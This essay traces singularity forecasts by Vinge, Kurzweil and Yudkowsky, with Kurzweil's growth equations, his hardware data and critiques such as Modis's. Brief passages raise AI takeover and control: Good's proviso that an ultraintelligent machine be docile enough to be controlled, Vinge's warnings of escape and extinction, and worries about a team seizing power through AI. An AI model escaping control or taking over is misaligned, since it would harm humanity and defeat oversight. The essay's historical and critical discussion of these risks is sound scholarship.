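
The sign Vinge considered most important has so far favoured his prediction. Engineers make today's strongest AI systems by training neural networks on large amounts of data rather than writing out the resulting behaviour line by line. This is much closer to the "teaching" of machines that Vinge hoped for than to the software engineering he feared would fail. It counts against one reason for expecting no singularity, but it does not show when one would happen.

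The dated claim is also harder to refute than it appears. Vinge attached no probability to his surprise. Read strictly, the sentence concerns when the event happens if it happens at all, so reaching 2030 without it would not contradict him. He took seriously the possibility that it would never happen. When he ranked the scenarios in September 1998, he put a very hard takeoff from finely distributed computer systems first, and second a future without a singularity because people never learn to manage complex software. By 2005 he called the singularity "not at all a sure thing", though he still thought it the most likely future that did not involve a catastrophe.

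### The exchange of 1998

Hanson thought that conversations about the singularity wandered too much for anyone to examine the idea properly. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he says he invited 34 people, including himself, to comment on Vinge's version of it. Thirteen did, among them More, Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Good and Drexler were invited but did not comment. Vinge answered the comments, and then anyone could join two weeks of discussion on the extropians' mailing list in September 1998. Hanson (1998), in *Vinge Discussion will be 9/6-19*, arranged for Vinge and the commentators to receive every message with "singularity" in its subject line. Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2013) reprinted eight of the comments in *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept*.

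Bostrom began by separating three claims that people called the singularity. "Verticality" is the claim that technological development will become extremely fast. "Superintelligence" is the claim that people will create superhuman artificial intelligence. "Unpredictability" is the claim that beyond a certain point we can foresee nothing, except perhaps what follows directly from physics. Vinge seemed to believe all three, but Bostrom could not tell whether Vinge's definition required all three, or whether there would still be a singularity if the first two came true and the third failed.

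Bostrom wanted to drop the third claim. He pointed out that it means we cannot know what the world will be like after a singularity, which is stronger than saying we know little about it. Anyone who believed this would have no reason to try to bring about a good singularity, since nobody could tell which present actions would help. The objection is especially serious for Vinge, because his advice about setting the initial conditions of the avalanche makes sense only if some conditions foreseeably lead to better results than others, and his warnings about escape and extinction are also predictions.

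Bostrom expected a superintelligence to spread through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several agents competed, economic reasoning should predict some of their behaviour. People could also influence what the first superintelligences valued, because people would create them or become them. A superintelligence with enough power would rearrange the world to suit its values, so a forecaster could make progress by asking which values its creators were likely to have.

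This last argument holds only if the creators get the values they intend. Bostrom acknowledged that a serious mistake could prevent this. He also conceded that a forecaster might know the goal but be unable to work out which arrangement of matter would best achieve it, or what living in that world would be like.

### The goldfish

Vinge had said that posthumans would be as far beyond our understanding as we are beyond that of goldfish. Hanson questioned the assumptions behind this comparison, that all creatures can be ranked on a single scale of intelligence and that none can understand anything far above it. He argued that the important difference is one of kind, between systems that can express and work with a very wide range of ideas, as human language allows, and systems that cannot. Goldfish fail to understand us mainly because they seem incapable of abstract understanding. Humans are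 capable of it, so he saw little reason to think that new concepts of mind could not be explained to us, or that we could not develop them ourselves. Groups of people also already understand and manage things too complex for any single member.

Hal Finney, another subscriber, argued that even creatures below Hanson's line can make some predictions. A butterfly does not understand people, but it treats them as large animals to be avoided, and since some people do try to catch butterflies, this crude model works. People might predict posthumans in the same limited way. The physicist Michael Nielsen argued from physical limits that apply to every mind. Signals faster than light appear to be impossible, and quantum mechanics forbids a machine that copies unknown quantum states. He also observed that prediction does not require certainty, only grounds for giving some futures a higher probability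 than others.

Together these arguments refute the claim that nothing can be known, but they leave much unknown. Hanson's point about abstraction concerns whether we could understand a posthuman idea once someone explained it, which is easier than thinking of it beforehand. A reader in 1800 could have learned how a radio works, but nobody then predicted broadcasting. Finney's butterfly can avoid a child with a net but has no warning of a new road through its meadow.

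### Vinge's retreat

In earlier conversations, most people had doubted that anyone could build a machine equal to a human. Vinge was surprised that these commentators mostly accepted such machines and instead disputed his claim that what followed would be unknowable. He wrote that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson, only considerations that supported his intuition. He still considered a mild form of the claim very credible, namely that progress in a superhuman world would differ in quality from past progress and be less knowable. In *Singularity*, a message that Hanson forwarded to the list, Vinge (1998) reduced his position to two points: that superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and that its existence would produce forms of progress that are "qualitatively less understandable" than earlier ones.

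Vinge even described a superhuman whom people could partly understand. Most of what happens in a human mind is unconscious, and the self-aware part is probably small. A superhuman might have a self-aware part not much deeper than ours, supported by a far more complicated unconscious that coordinates huge amounts of information. To an observer, it would seem like a person with extraordinarily good intuition.

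Vinge retreated only partly, since he said his intuition still supported the strong claim. But he also said he enjoyed speculating about superhumans, and that in a soft takeoff such speculation would be a matter of life and death. This is hard to reconcile with a belief that nothing useful can be learned.

Hanson accepted the milder wording, writing that "qualitatively less understandable" was difficult to object to. The remaining dispute was about timing. Most thoughtful people, he wrote, would grant that our descendants might become very hard to imagine over a billion years, but Vinge expected this within a few years of the first superhuman machines. Hanson was less pleased with the discussion as a whole. He concluded that Vinge seemed to mean by "singularity" just that big changes would come with superhumans, and that Vinge would not elaborate on or defend his more dramatic opinions about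 when and how fast those changes would come.

Michael Lorrey suggested instead that the singularity is a horizon that moves ahead of the observer, so people who improve along with their technology will never reach it. Vinge agreed that someone who became greater than human might well see it that way, but he still preferred "singularity" because a horizon implies that the traveller remains the same person. He thought the change from a four-cell human embryo to a child, for example, was too large to call simply an enhancement. On this view, a person might pass through the singularity without ever meeting anything incomprehensible, but it would be doubtful whether they were still the same person.

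## Kurzweil's position: accelerating returns and a merger with machines

Ray Kurzweil expects people to merge with their machines and remain human, whereas Vinge doubted that anyone could pass through the singularity and still be the same person. Kurzweil also thinks he knows roughly when this will happen, because in his view technology improves along curves regular enough to extrapolate. He has long predicted that a machine will match human intelligence by 2029 and that the singularity will come in 2045. He kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), the sequel to *The Singularity Is Near* (2005).

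### The law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argues that each stage of an evolutionary process supplies better tools for the next, so the process speeds up. He treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution. The first cells took billions of years to appear, while *Homo sapiens* took only hundreds of thousands. People then took tens of thousands of years to develop sharp edges, fire and the wheel, but by the year 1000 a major change took only a century or two. As computers become more cost-effective, people also spend more on developing them, and this second feedback makes the growth rate itself increase.

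Kurzweil argues that technological growth continues because inventors turn to a new method as the old one nears its limit. Each method, which he calls a paradigm, follows an S-curve: it improves slowly, then fast, then hardly at all. He counted five paradigms in computing, from electromechanical calculators through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits. He plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 machines from the twentieth century and found that it doubled every three years before 1950, then every two years, and every year by about 2000. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

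He thinks most forecasters miss this because any short stretch of an exponential curve looks straight. They project the current pace, whereas he had the pace doubling every decade, which would give the twenty-first century about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. He seems to have counted each decade at the pace reached by its end, since

$$20 + 40 + 80 + \dots + 10{,}240 = 20{,}460 \text{ years}.$$

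If the pace rises smoothly instead, the total is nearer 15,000 years. A larger problem is that nobody has a unit for a "year of progress". Calculations per second can be measured, but any estimate of the general rate of progress depends on which inventions people count and how much they think each one changed.

For Kurzweil, the singularity is the nearly vertical part of the curve, where change looks infinitely fast to an unenhanced human although the growth rate stays finite. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) compared it to the event horizon of a black hole, which is difficult but not impossible to see past. His singularity is therefore compatible with More's surge.

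### The equations

More and Kurzweil include the model behind the law. Let $V$ be the computing power a fixed sum of money buys and $W$ the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that power is proportional to knowledge, and that computers add to knowledge at a rate proportional to their power:

$$V = c_1 W, \qquad \frac{dW}{dt} = c_2 V = c_1 c_2 W.$$

Knowledge then grows exponentially. The printed equations omit the starting stock of knowledge, $W_0$, which is needed because knowledge that starts at zero would never grow.

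His data showed a shrinking doubling time, so he added spending on computers, which grows exponentially at some rate $g$ of its own. Writing $k$ for the combined constants gives

$$\frac{dW}{dt} = k e^{gt} W, \qquad W = W_0 \exp\left[\frac{k}{g}\left(e^{gt} - 1\right)\right].$$

This is a true double exponential, with one exponential inside another. Kurzweil's printed solution instead simplifies to $W = A e^{Ct^2}$, which would be correct if spending rose linearly, but he still called it a double exponential. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) gave Kurzweil's solution under the same name.

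The two formulas differ in how the growth rate changes. If knowledge is growing by 10% a year and spending doubles every decade, the rate reaches 20%, 40% and then 80% over the next three decades under the correct formula, but 20%, 30% and 40% under the printed one. The error does not weaken Kurzweil's argument, since the correct solution grows faster than the one he gave.

Hans Moravec thought that making power merely proportional to knowledge was too pessimistic. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) pointed out that independent innovations multiply one another. A better algorithm may halve the work, a better chip layout may double the speed, and together they give a factor of four. Power then grows exponentially with knowledge, $V = e^W$. If computers do all the research, so that $dW/dt = V$, and $W$ starts at zero, the solution is

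$$W = -\ln(1-t), \qquad V = \frac{1}{1-t}.$$

Both become infinite at $t = 1$. Adding humans who work at a steady pace does not remove the infinity.

Moravec soon decided that $V = e^W$ was too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete. He then looked for the weakest assumption that still gave infinity. If each computer's power grows with knowledge and the number of computers does too, total power grows as $W^2$, which is already enough. Four years later, in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (2003) solved the cases in between. For growth of the form $dW/dt = rW^a$ with $W = 1$ at the start, any exponent $a$ above 1 gives infinity at

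$$t = \frac{1}{r(a-1)}.$$

Here $r$ is the growth rate at the start. With $r$ at 2% a year, the dates are as follows:

| Exponent $a$ | Years until the formula becomes infinite |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50 |
| 1.5 | 100 |
| 1.1 | 500 |
| 1.01 | 5,000 |
| 1 | never |

So a "singularity at a finite date" may be very far off. Moravec also found an equation only slightly stronger than the exponential one, $dW/dt = W(1 + \ln W)$, whose solution is $\exp(e^t - 1)$, the double exponential that Kurzweil's spending model should have produced.

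Kurzweil preferred models in which growth stays finite. In an exchange that Sandberg quotes, he found it hard to justify an exponent above 1. He argued that a network's value to each user grows only with the logarithm of its size, so a network of $n$ people is worth about $n \ln n$. If the formulas did lead to infinity, he assumed that the real outcome would fall just short of it.

Kurzweil's own remarks sometimes suggest otherwise. In Edge's *WHAT'S YOUR LAW?* (2004) he called innovation "multiplicative, not additive", which is Moravec's reason for $V = e^W$. Sandberg also wondered why spending should grow at its own fixed rate, when knowledge presumably makes the world richer. Any such feedback would make the model reach infinity again. Because small changes in assumptions about $W$, which nobody has measured, can produce steady growth, explosive growth or infinity, the forecast has to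 rest on the data.

### What a thousand dollars buys

Kurzweil fitted the twentieth-century data with a formula for the calculations per second that $1,000 buys in the year $y$:

$$P(y) = 10^{\,6 \times 3.4^{(y-1900)/100} \,-\, 11}.$$

This one is a true double exponential. It gives these values:

| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1925 | 0.0014 | 3.0 years |
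| 1955 | 6 | 2.1 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 1.2 years |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 11 months |
| 2045 | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 8 months |

Kurzweil estimated the brain's capacity at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, based on 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second in each connection. He concluded that $1,000 would buy this much computing capacity around 2023. His arithmetic is correct, since his formula gives a date late that year.

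Hardware probably fell short of the formula even at the start. In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil wrote that the industry was adding a million instructions per second per $1,000 every day. With a doubling every year, that implies a total of about half a billion instructions per second per $1,000, a fifth of what the formula gives for 2000. But an instruction is not quite the same as a calculation, and he explained that his figures from 2000 onwards assumed neural-network calculations, which he thought were at least a hundred times cheaper than conventional ones.

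By 2023 the gap was clearer. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 4090, then the fastest consumer graphics card, had a list price of $1,599, or roughly $900 in 2000 dollars. Its rated peak was about 83 trillion ordinary (32-bit) operations per second, which is 130 times too slow for the formula. A fairer comparison uses the less precise 8-bit arithmetic that is often good enough for neural networks. The card could do about 660 trillion of those operations per second, which is still 16 times too slow, and its price doesn't include the rest of the computer.

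Kurzweil has always said that errors of this size shift his dates by only a few years. A factor of 16 is four doublings, so he is right if the doubling time is under a year. But the RTX 5090 of early 2025 offered about the same rated 32-bit speed per dollar as its predecessor, the RTX 4090, when the formula required more than a fivefold improvement. Two graphics cards are too few to establish a trend, but they suggest that the doubling time is no longer shrinking, and the later dates depend on it continuing to shrink.

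The estimate of the brain's computing capacity is also uncertain enough that the prediction could still be right. Kurzweil mentioned a suggestion by Moravec and others that an efficient simulation needs about a thousand times less computation than the neurons could in theory perform. That would be 20 trillion operations per second, and the 2023 card could already perform four times as many. It is therefore an open question whether hardware has fallen short of the brain, even though it has fallen short of Kurzweil's curve.

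### The software of intelligence

Kurzweil agreed that a computer as powerful as a brain would not think like one without the right software, which was also Vinge's worry. By Kurzweil's figures, programming alone would not produce that software in time. He estimated in More and Kurzweil that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years. Between 2002 and 2029 programmers would become some 23 times as productive, while hardware that doubled every year would improve more than a hundred million times.

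Kurzweil therefore proposed to copy the design of the brain. Researchers could slice and scan a frozen brain, and by about 2030 robots the size of blood cells could scan a living one from inside its capillaries. Researchers would not need to copy every connection, because each region repeats the same few circuits many times. They would work out what a region does and build something that does the same. Kurzweil's main example was Lloyd Watts's working software model of part of the human hearing system. By 2002, he said, researchers had modelled at least two dozen of the brain's several hundred regions, and he thought it conservative to expect the rest by 2029.

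To show that the task was manageable, Kurzweil pointed to the genome, which compresses to about 23 million bytes, only half of which specify the brain's initial design. That limits how much information evolution had to supply, but the result could still be very hard to understand, because a short set of instructions can produce a very complicated object, especially when living cells carry them out. Kurzweil himself added that experience makes the brain more than ten million times as complex as its initial design.

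AI has since advanced mostly through trained neural networks, without engineers first having to work out how the brain's regions operate. Kurzweil had listed this possibility in 2001, writing that people would train networks to understand language, that computers would read on their own by the second decade of the century, and that they could then read all of the world's literature. This closely describes how language models came about, and the date was nearly right. Slow progress in understanding the brain therefore no longer counts for much against his forecast of 2029, since brain research was only the most detailed of his arguments that the software was possible.

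### Still human

Kurzweil would not consider machines matching people in 2029 a singularity. He told More that passing the Turing test, in which a machine converses well enough to be taken for a person, would not by itself alter human identity. The other technologies would need until about 2045 to mature. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) reports his forecast that by then, merging with machines will have made people effectively a billion times more intelligent.

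Kurzweil expects this to happen gradually, as people connect their brains to machines and the biological share of their thinking shrinks. He objected to More's phrase "the remaining human future" and preferred to call the later period "post biological", because the new minds would derive from human designs and from the study of human brains, and would carry on human values, or at least "that is what we need to strive for". Superhuman minds would serve unenhanced people like "transcendent servants", using only a trivial part of the superhuman minds' capacity.

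"Human" here describes a civilisation and its origins, which leaves open Vinge's question about the individual. Kurzweil discusses that question more frankly than one might expect. He imagines a machine that scans his brain and builds a perfect copy while he sleeps. The copy remembers his childhood in Queens and insists that it is Ray Kurzweil, but the old Ray is still in bed and would not agree to die just because a copy exists. He then imagines surgeons replacing his brain bit by bit. He feels like himself after every operation, but the result is the same as if they had copied him and then destroyed the original. Yet the body replaces its particles all the time, and nobody thinks they have died. He left the puzzle unsolved in 2001, and later suggested that people should think of themselves as a continuing pattern rather than as particular matter.

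Kurzweil's claim about values is weaker than his claim about descent, because a mind could derive from human brains and still want things that no human has wanted, just as children disagree with their parents. With the words "strive for," he concedes that the outcome is not automatic, but he treats the acceleration itself as practically unstoppable and says that world wars and the Depression barely disturbed the trends. When More argued that the slower parts of society would hold back the faster ones, Kurzweil replied that people who plough with oxen have not slowed down Intel. This reply works for chips but less well for a merger with the brain, which requires surgery, medical trials and each person's willingness to have it done.

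### How the dates have fared

In October 2010 Kurzweil reviewed 147 of his own predictions, most of them for 2009. He marked 115 as entirely correct, 12 as essentially correct (86% in total), and only three as plainly wrong. But when Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked volunteers to assess the predictions for 2009, they judged fewer than half of them true or mostly true. He later repeated the exercise with the predictions for 2019, and the volunteers marked more than half as false.

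Honest judges could easily differ this much. In *Accelerating Intelligence*, Kurzweil forecast that by 2009 "computers will disappear", that glasses and contact lenses would write displays directly onto the retina, and that people would have very fast wireless connections at all times. The prediction about displays was wrong. The one about wireless connections was partly right, depending on where one lived and what counts as very fast. A generous judge could say computers had disappeared into the phones in people's pockets, while a strict one could point to the laptops still on their desks. Judges who count each clause separately will also get a different percentage from those who grade the whole picture.

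Numerical predictions are more useful. In 2001 Kurzweil expected supercomputers to reach 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second by 2010, and the fastest machine passed that speed on the standard benchmark in 2013. His date was about three years too early, which is good for a forecast made nine years ahead. His predictions about what would follow Moore's law were less successful. Manufacturers now stack some components, but computing still relies on flat silicon chips, and nanotubes have not replaced them.

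Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 is still open. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, he has a $20,000 bet with the computing pioneer Mitchell Kapor that an AI will pass as human by then. The magazine reported objections from neuroscientists and AI researchers that nobody had more than the faintest idea how to achieve this. That objection is weaker now that computers hold fluent conversations on almost any subject.

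But Kurzweil's claim has also become broader. In 2002 the milestone was the Turing test. More recently he has said, as quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace*, that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do". Taken literally, this includes plumbing and nursing, so a machine could win him the bet and still fall far short of the newer claim.

### Do the curves flatten?

The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis objects that Kurzweil extrapolates exponentials, when nothing in nature follows one for long. Modis (2006), in *The Singularity Myth*, accused him of ridiculing people who extend straight lines on ordinary paper while doing the same thing on logarithmic paper. According to Modis, real growth follows a logistic curve, in which the speed depends both on the size $X$ already reached and on the room left below a ceiling $M$:

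$$\frac{dX}{dt} = \alpha X\left(1 - \frac{X}{M}\right).$$

While $X$ is small, the bracket is close to 1 and the growth looks exponential. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) calculated that the matching exponential is 15% too high when $X$ reaches 13% of the ceiling, and double the actual value when $X$ reaches half the ceiling.

Modis then tried to work out where the ceiling lies. Kurzweil had written that many technologies were approaching the "knee" of their curves, where growth becomes explosive. Modis looked at American oil production, world population and transistor counts, and found that the knee came at 7% to 13% of the ceiling. Anything now at its knee could therefore grow at most about fourteenfold, which is far too little for a singularity.

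Modis had himself pointed out the flaw in this argument, which is that an exponential curve has no knee. It rises by the same percentage over every equal interval, and the apparent bend moves when the scale of the graph changes. He was right to criticise Kurzweil for treating the knee as a feature of the curve, but a ceiling calculated from an apparent bend is no more reliable. A logistic curve at 1% of its ceiling differs from an exponential by only 1%, and ordinary noise in the data would hide that difference.

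His own forecast for chips shows the danger. In 2012 he expected less than another eightfold increase in transistors per processor. Intel's Poulson chip of that year had 3.1 billion transistors, and Nvidia's H100 of 2022 has 80 billion, about 26 times as many. The H100 is a different kind of processor, but his estimate was still plainly too low.

Kurzweil accepts that growth must eventually end. In his 2005 book, under the heading "The Criticism from Malthus", he argues that the physical limits of computation are so remote that the trends can continue well past the singularity. In his view, individual S-curves flatten sooner, but a new one takes over each time. Modis replied that the envelope of a chain of S-curves is itself S-shaped, so it also flattens. He added in *there will be no singularity extended* (2011) that slow periods separate one curve from the next.

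American oil, one of Modis's best examples, has since supported both men's views. Annual output peaked in 1970 and declined for decades, as Modis's curve implied. Then drillers learned to extract oil from shale, and output passed the old record in 2018. A new method did start a new curve, as Kurzweil would expect, but output took 48 years to pass its earlier peak. A pause even a quarter as long in computing would ruin a forecast that depends on doublings every few months. Kurzweil's record of earlier switches in computing is evidence that inventors find new methods, but it covers only four switches and doesn't guarantee that the next will come on time.

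### Were the milestones picked to fit?

Kurzweil also plotted major events since the beginning of the universe, from the formation of galaxies to the internet, and found that the gaps between them shrink steadily. In the 2005 book, he responded to the obvious objection that he had chosen events to fit this pattern. He said he had used fifteen lists by different compilers, and that they all showed the same acceleration.

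Modis was in a good position to check this because the data came from his own articles. He had collected fourteen lists and had said at the time that two of them were not independent. One had arrived without dates, which he supplied himself, and the other consisted of his own guesses. Kurzweil then added a fifteenth list, the average of thirteen of the others. Only Carl Sagan's list covered the whole period with its own dates. Modis had also drawn the opposite conclusion from the same material. He thought a logistic curve fitted slightly better and that milestones would soon start to become less frequent, though he warned against taking either fit seriously.

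Even fifteen independent lists would not have shown that progress is accelerating. Sandberg points out that people have more information about recent times and find recent events more dramatic. Suppose that every compiler names three events from the last hundred years, three from the thousand years before that, three from the ten thousand before that, and so on. The gaps between events will shrink towards the present on every list, whatever happened in history. A compiler with the same habit in 1800 would have found that progress was about to become infinitely fast. Adding more compilers answers the charge that Kurzweil chose the events himself, but it does not remove a bias they all share.

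The computing data do not have this weakness, because nobody has to judge how important a calculation is. They support the claim that the computing power money buys has grown rapidly over a long period, and that this growth accelerated for most of the twentieth century. The milestones were meant to show that the growth follows a much older law, which could be trusted to continue when a particular technology reached its limits, but they are too weak as evidence to show this.

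## Yudkowsky's position: superintelligence as a project

Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted people to bring about the singularity on purpose. Kurzweil's forecast rests on a long trend that doesn't depend on anyone in particular, but Yudkowsky relied on an argument by I. J. Good that requires only one machine. If the argument is sound, a small team of programmers could cause the singularity, even if the team is careless.

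### Good's argument

Good had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's code-breaking team during the Second World War. He made the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), and an excerpt on the e-book site Bookmate quotes the central passage. It runs roughly as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity.
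2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is thus the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

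Good left part of the third step unstated. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine, and it is better at design than they are, so it should be able to improve their work, and therefore itself. He did not show that each improvement would make the next one easy enough to keep the process going. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky later called this the key issue and named it the returns on cognitive reinvestment.

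Good also took the first machine for granted. Good (1962) had suggested that the main problem was perhaps to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's intelligence could then probably be built for many times the expense, and a baby Newton would cost only slightly more. People could educate this machine, teach it how it was constructed and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. He expected "an explosive development in science" at that stage.

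The condition about docility does not follow from the earlier steps, which concern what the machine can do, not what it is willing to do. The condition is also slightly circular, because people would learn how to control the machine from the machine itself, so it would have to cooperate before they knew how to make it cooperate. Good nevertheless began the paper by claiming that "the survival of man depends on the early construction" of an ultraintelligent machine. By 1998 he suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", according to an autobiographical note that James Barrat quotes in *Our Final Invention*.

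### From an essay to a plan

Yudkowsky came to the subject through Vinge. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, a mailing-list post from 1998, he recalled taking Vinge's *True Names* out of a library and reading on page 47 that history would reach "a kind of singularity". He thought Vinge was right and knew at once what he would do with his life.

Within months, aged seventeen, Yudkowsky published the essay "Staring into the Singularity". Yudkowsky (1996), in *Sites*, announced it as an attempt to show how incomprehensible beings smarter than humans would be, and to explain why discussing life after the singularity was futile. Its "Interim Meaning Of Life" was to get to the singularity as fast as possible. Laurel Papworth (2005), in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, quotes the opening, which has the same shrinking doubling times as his later letter to the programmers' magazine. He arrived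 at the year 2021 from current computing speeds and an estimate of the brain's processing power, then added that he would like to do it sooner. The date was wrong, but the remark shows that, unlike a forecaster, he thought effort could change it.

The essay's two messages are hard to reconcile because, as Bostrom later objected to Vinge, nobody can aim for a good future that is wholly unknowable. Yudkowsky soon relaxed the first message. In *Singularity Analysis* (Yudkowsky, 1998), he offered "a series of educated guesses" about a subject on which he had called speculation futile two years earlier.

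Some extropians disliked the essay's tone. In December 1996 one wrote that there was no heaven and would be no singularity, and that a wonderful posthuman future would take critical thinking and hard work. "Don't accuse *me* of lying idle," Yudkowsky replied, pointing to the guide he had published on raising human intelligence with existing technology. Another subscriber, Twirlip, doubted that one could extrapolate from damaged brains through healthy ones to superhuman ones, since the curve "could plateau at some universal point". Yudkowsky answered with the essay's definition of smartness, which covers what a mind finds obvious, what it can invent and what it can comprehend. This describes what a smarter mind would have more of, but it does not answer Twirlip's objection because it does not show that much more is possible.

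Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Plan to Singularity*, then described how to build such a mind. Programmers would write a "seed AI", which would start out less intelligent than a human but could redesign itself, then use its improved intelligence to do so again. He thought this was too much work for any one project, so volunteers would develop the core as open-source software, and companies would pay for early versions because they made other programs cheaper to write and debug. Humans, he argued, have a part of the brain for vision but none for code, so a human programmer is like a blind painter. A nonprofit institute, starting with one or two full-time developers, would fund the final stage on rented supercomputers.

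Yudkowsky's target date for superintelligence was 2010, though he preferred 2005. He feared that nanotechnology, which would build things molecule by molecule, would make possible a war that could sterilise the Earth, and he estimated that the project had to be finished by 2010 to come first. He did not present either year as the most likely date. Success meant creating at least one mind beyond the human level that was powerful enough to prevent such a catastrophe.

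Much of the plan was obsolete within months. After the Singularity Institute was founded in July 2000, Yudkowsky added a note that a private research team would write the seed AI and that the open-source industry might be unnecessary. Neither a seed AI nor nanotechnological weapons had appeared by the end of 2010. The absence of the weapons weakened his argument more, because they were his reason for the deadline. His guess about source code has proved more accurate. Writing and debugging programs is now one of the main tasks for which companies pay to use AI systems, though engineers did not develop these systems in the way he planned.

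### The definitional principles

The Singularitarian Principles, dated the same day as the plan, described the people who should carry it out. In an early draft, Yudkowsky had tried to write principles exact enough to apply even to a singularitarian AI, but he had to qualify them so heavily that most stopped being interesting. He therefore kept four as part of the definition of a Singularitarian and offered five more as a description that members could dispute.

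Under the principle he called Singularity, people could hold almost any view of the event. One person might expect only rapid economic growth that ends poverty, and another a universe full of minds beyond human understanding. Yudkowsky thought they should still make about the same decisions now. But he expected the idea to change anyone who took it seriously, because people who try to imagine a far more rational mind begin to notice where their own falls short.

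Yudkowsky redefined both halves of the word "singularitarian". He changed the meaning of "-arian" from someone who believes in a thing to someone who actively promotes it, and the meaning of "singularity" from the idea to the event itself. A singularitarian was "one who acts to increase the chance of a Singularity". He graded the effort, giving 25% for helping when an opportunity turns up, 50% for looking for opportunities, and 80% for planning and creating them. He admitted that for the time being the activism of many members might consist of waiting for something to do.

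Under Ultratechnology, the singularity is a natural event that people cause with machines. Yudkowsky distinguished technology, where you get a result by pressing a button, from magic, where you get it by chanting a spell. A member could privately identify the singularity with the Apocalypse if the belief stayed out of the engineering, but anyone whose real aim was Armageddon should call himself an "Armageddonist". Yudkowsky insisted on this because he expected people with mystical ideas to take over the word once it became known.

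Globalism excludes people who want a singularity only for themselves. Suppose a woman wants to be the first person to upload her mind because she believes that person will control the universe. She is working towards a singularity, but Yudkowsky called such people "posthumanists", because a singularitarian must be willing to share whatever fate he expects for most of humanity. If he thinks the first group to build an AI will win everything, he must be content for another singularitarian to build it. He need not be an altruist, just as a libertarian may have selfish reasons for wanting liberty for everyone. The rule is sensible but difficult to enforce, since a team that wants power for itself has an incentive to claim that it is acting for humanity.

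### The descriptive principles

Apotheosis is the hope that every human being can grow endlessly in mind and strength of personality, without dying. Yudkowsky called this possible but refused to promise it. Solidarity is the view that humanity's best chance of survival lies in creating the singularity as fast as possible.

Yudkowsky used a historical argument to claim that people should value intelligence above any ideology, including singularitarianism. A Neanderthal could not have followed the moral arguments that persuade us, and Yudkowsky believed he would have got everything wrong without what he had learned in the previous five years. He concluded that arguments just as important were still undiscovered.

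Under the principle of independence, each singularitarian pursues the singularity as a personal goal, and would carry on even if all the others died. When Alice pays for Bob's plan and Bob hires Carol to write the program, none of them owes the others gratitude or obedience, because each is using the others to reach their own goal. Yudkowsky warned that this principle might reflect his own philosophy more than the other principles did, and that it remained to be seen how well it would work.

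Nonsuppression was the most surprising, because he believed nanotechnology would inevitably lead to a very short planetwide war, yet he opposed banning or even regulating its development. He argued that a ban in the democracies would leave the work to rogue states and terrorists. Suppression would also lead transhumanists to waste their effort sabotaging one another, since some of them thought nanotechnology was the key to the future and AI would kill everyone. He also argued that no human could safely claim to know better than the people developing the technology, and compared suppression to steering a car "by shooting out the tires". He did accept controls on the spread of finished weapons.

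His remaining argument was the political one that a law on nanotechnology would make laws on AI and brain-computer interfaces more likely. This supports leaving nanotechnology unregulated only if unregulated AI is the safer of the two, which his opponents denied.

### The case for speed

About 150,000 people die every day, and Yudkowsky expected a friendly superintelligence to eliminate most causes of death. At that rate, about 55 million people die during each year of delay. All four of his grandparents were alive, and he did not want them to die.

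The deaths are a reason to hurry only if hurrying does not make the outcome worse. The world then had about six billion people, and just under 1% of them died each year. If an extra year of work lowered the risk of extinction by more than one percentage point, waiting would have saved more of the people then living than hurrying.

Yudkowsky also saw the danger of war as a reason to build superintelligence. He wrote that sooner or later someone would create either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and that people could choose only which came first. He preferred superintelligence because an intelligence, unlike a weapon, "can have conscience."

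He also thought some generation would have to face the choice. Within a thousand years someone would build an AI or start altering brains, whatever the safeguards, and in a million years even evolution would produce superintelligence. A delay would leave humanity with the same basic options. The coercion needed to enforce it would also drive the research into secrecy.

This argument overlooks the possibility that a later generation, facing the same choice, might have learned how to build a safe machine. Gordon Worley came close to conceding this in *Singularitarian FAQ*, where he rated the current chance of a bad outcome as high because nobody had experience of writing a general intelligence, let alone a friendly one. He still opposed delay, arguing that research would bring the singularity closer and make it safer at the same time. That is true only if safety work keeps up with capability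 work, and he gave no reason to expect that. Worley also reported that if no singularity had happened by 2030, most singularitarians would conclude that some disaster had prevented it, a view that largely discounted the possibility that AI was simply difficult to build.

### What he kept from extropianism

"The intellectual heritage of Singularitarianism comes from transhumanism and Extropianism," Yudkowsky wrote, and he credited both with strong individualism and an open distrust of authority. The principles of Independence and Nonsuppression reflect both traits. He also traced singularitarianism to "transhumanist anarchocapitalism", the view that markets could replace the state, and through it to libertarian science fiction.

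Yudkowsky's priorities differed from those of the extropians. Max More asked people to start improving themselves in many ways at once, whereas a singularitarian could concentrate on one project and leave most other problems to the minds it produced. Yudkowsky also disliked the selfishness he found at the root of several transhumanist philosophies, and attributed it to an overreaction against communism. He wrote of "the true Utopia", although More rejected the idea of a perfect society.

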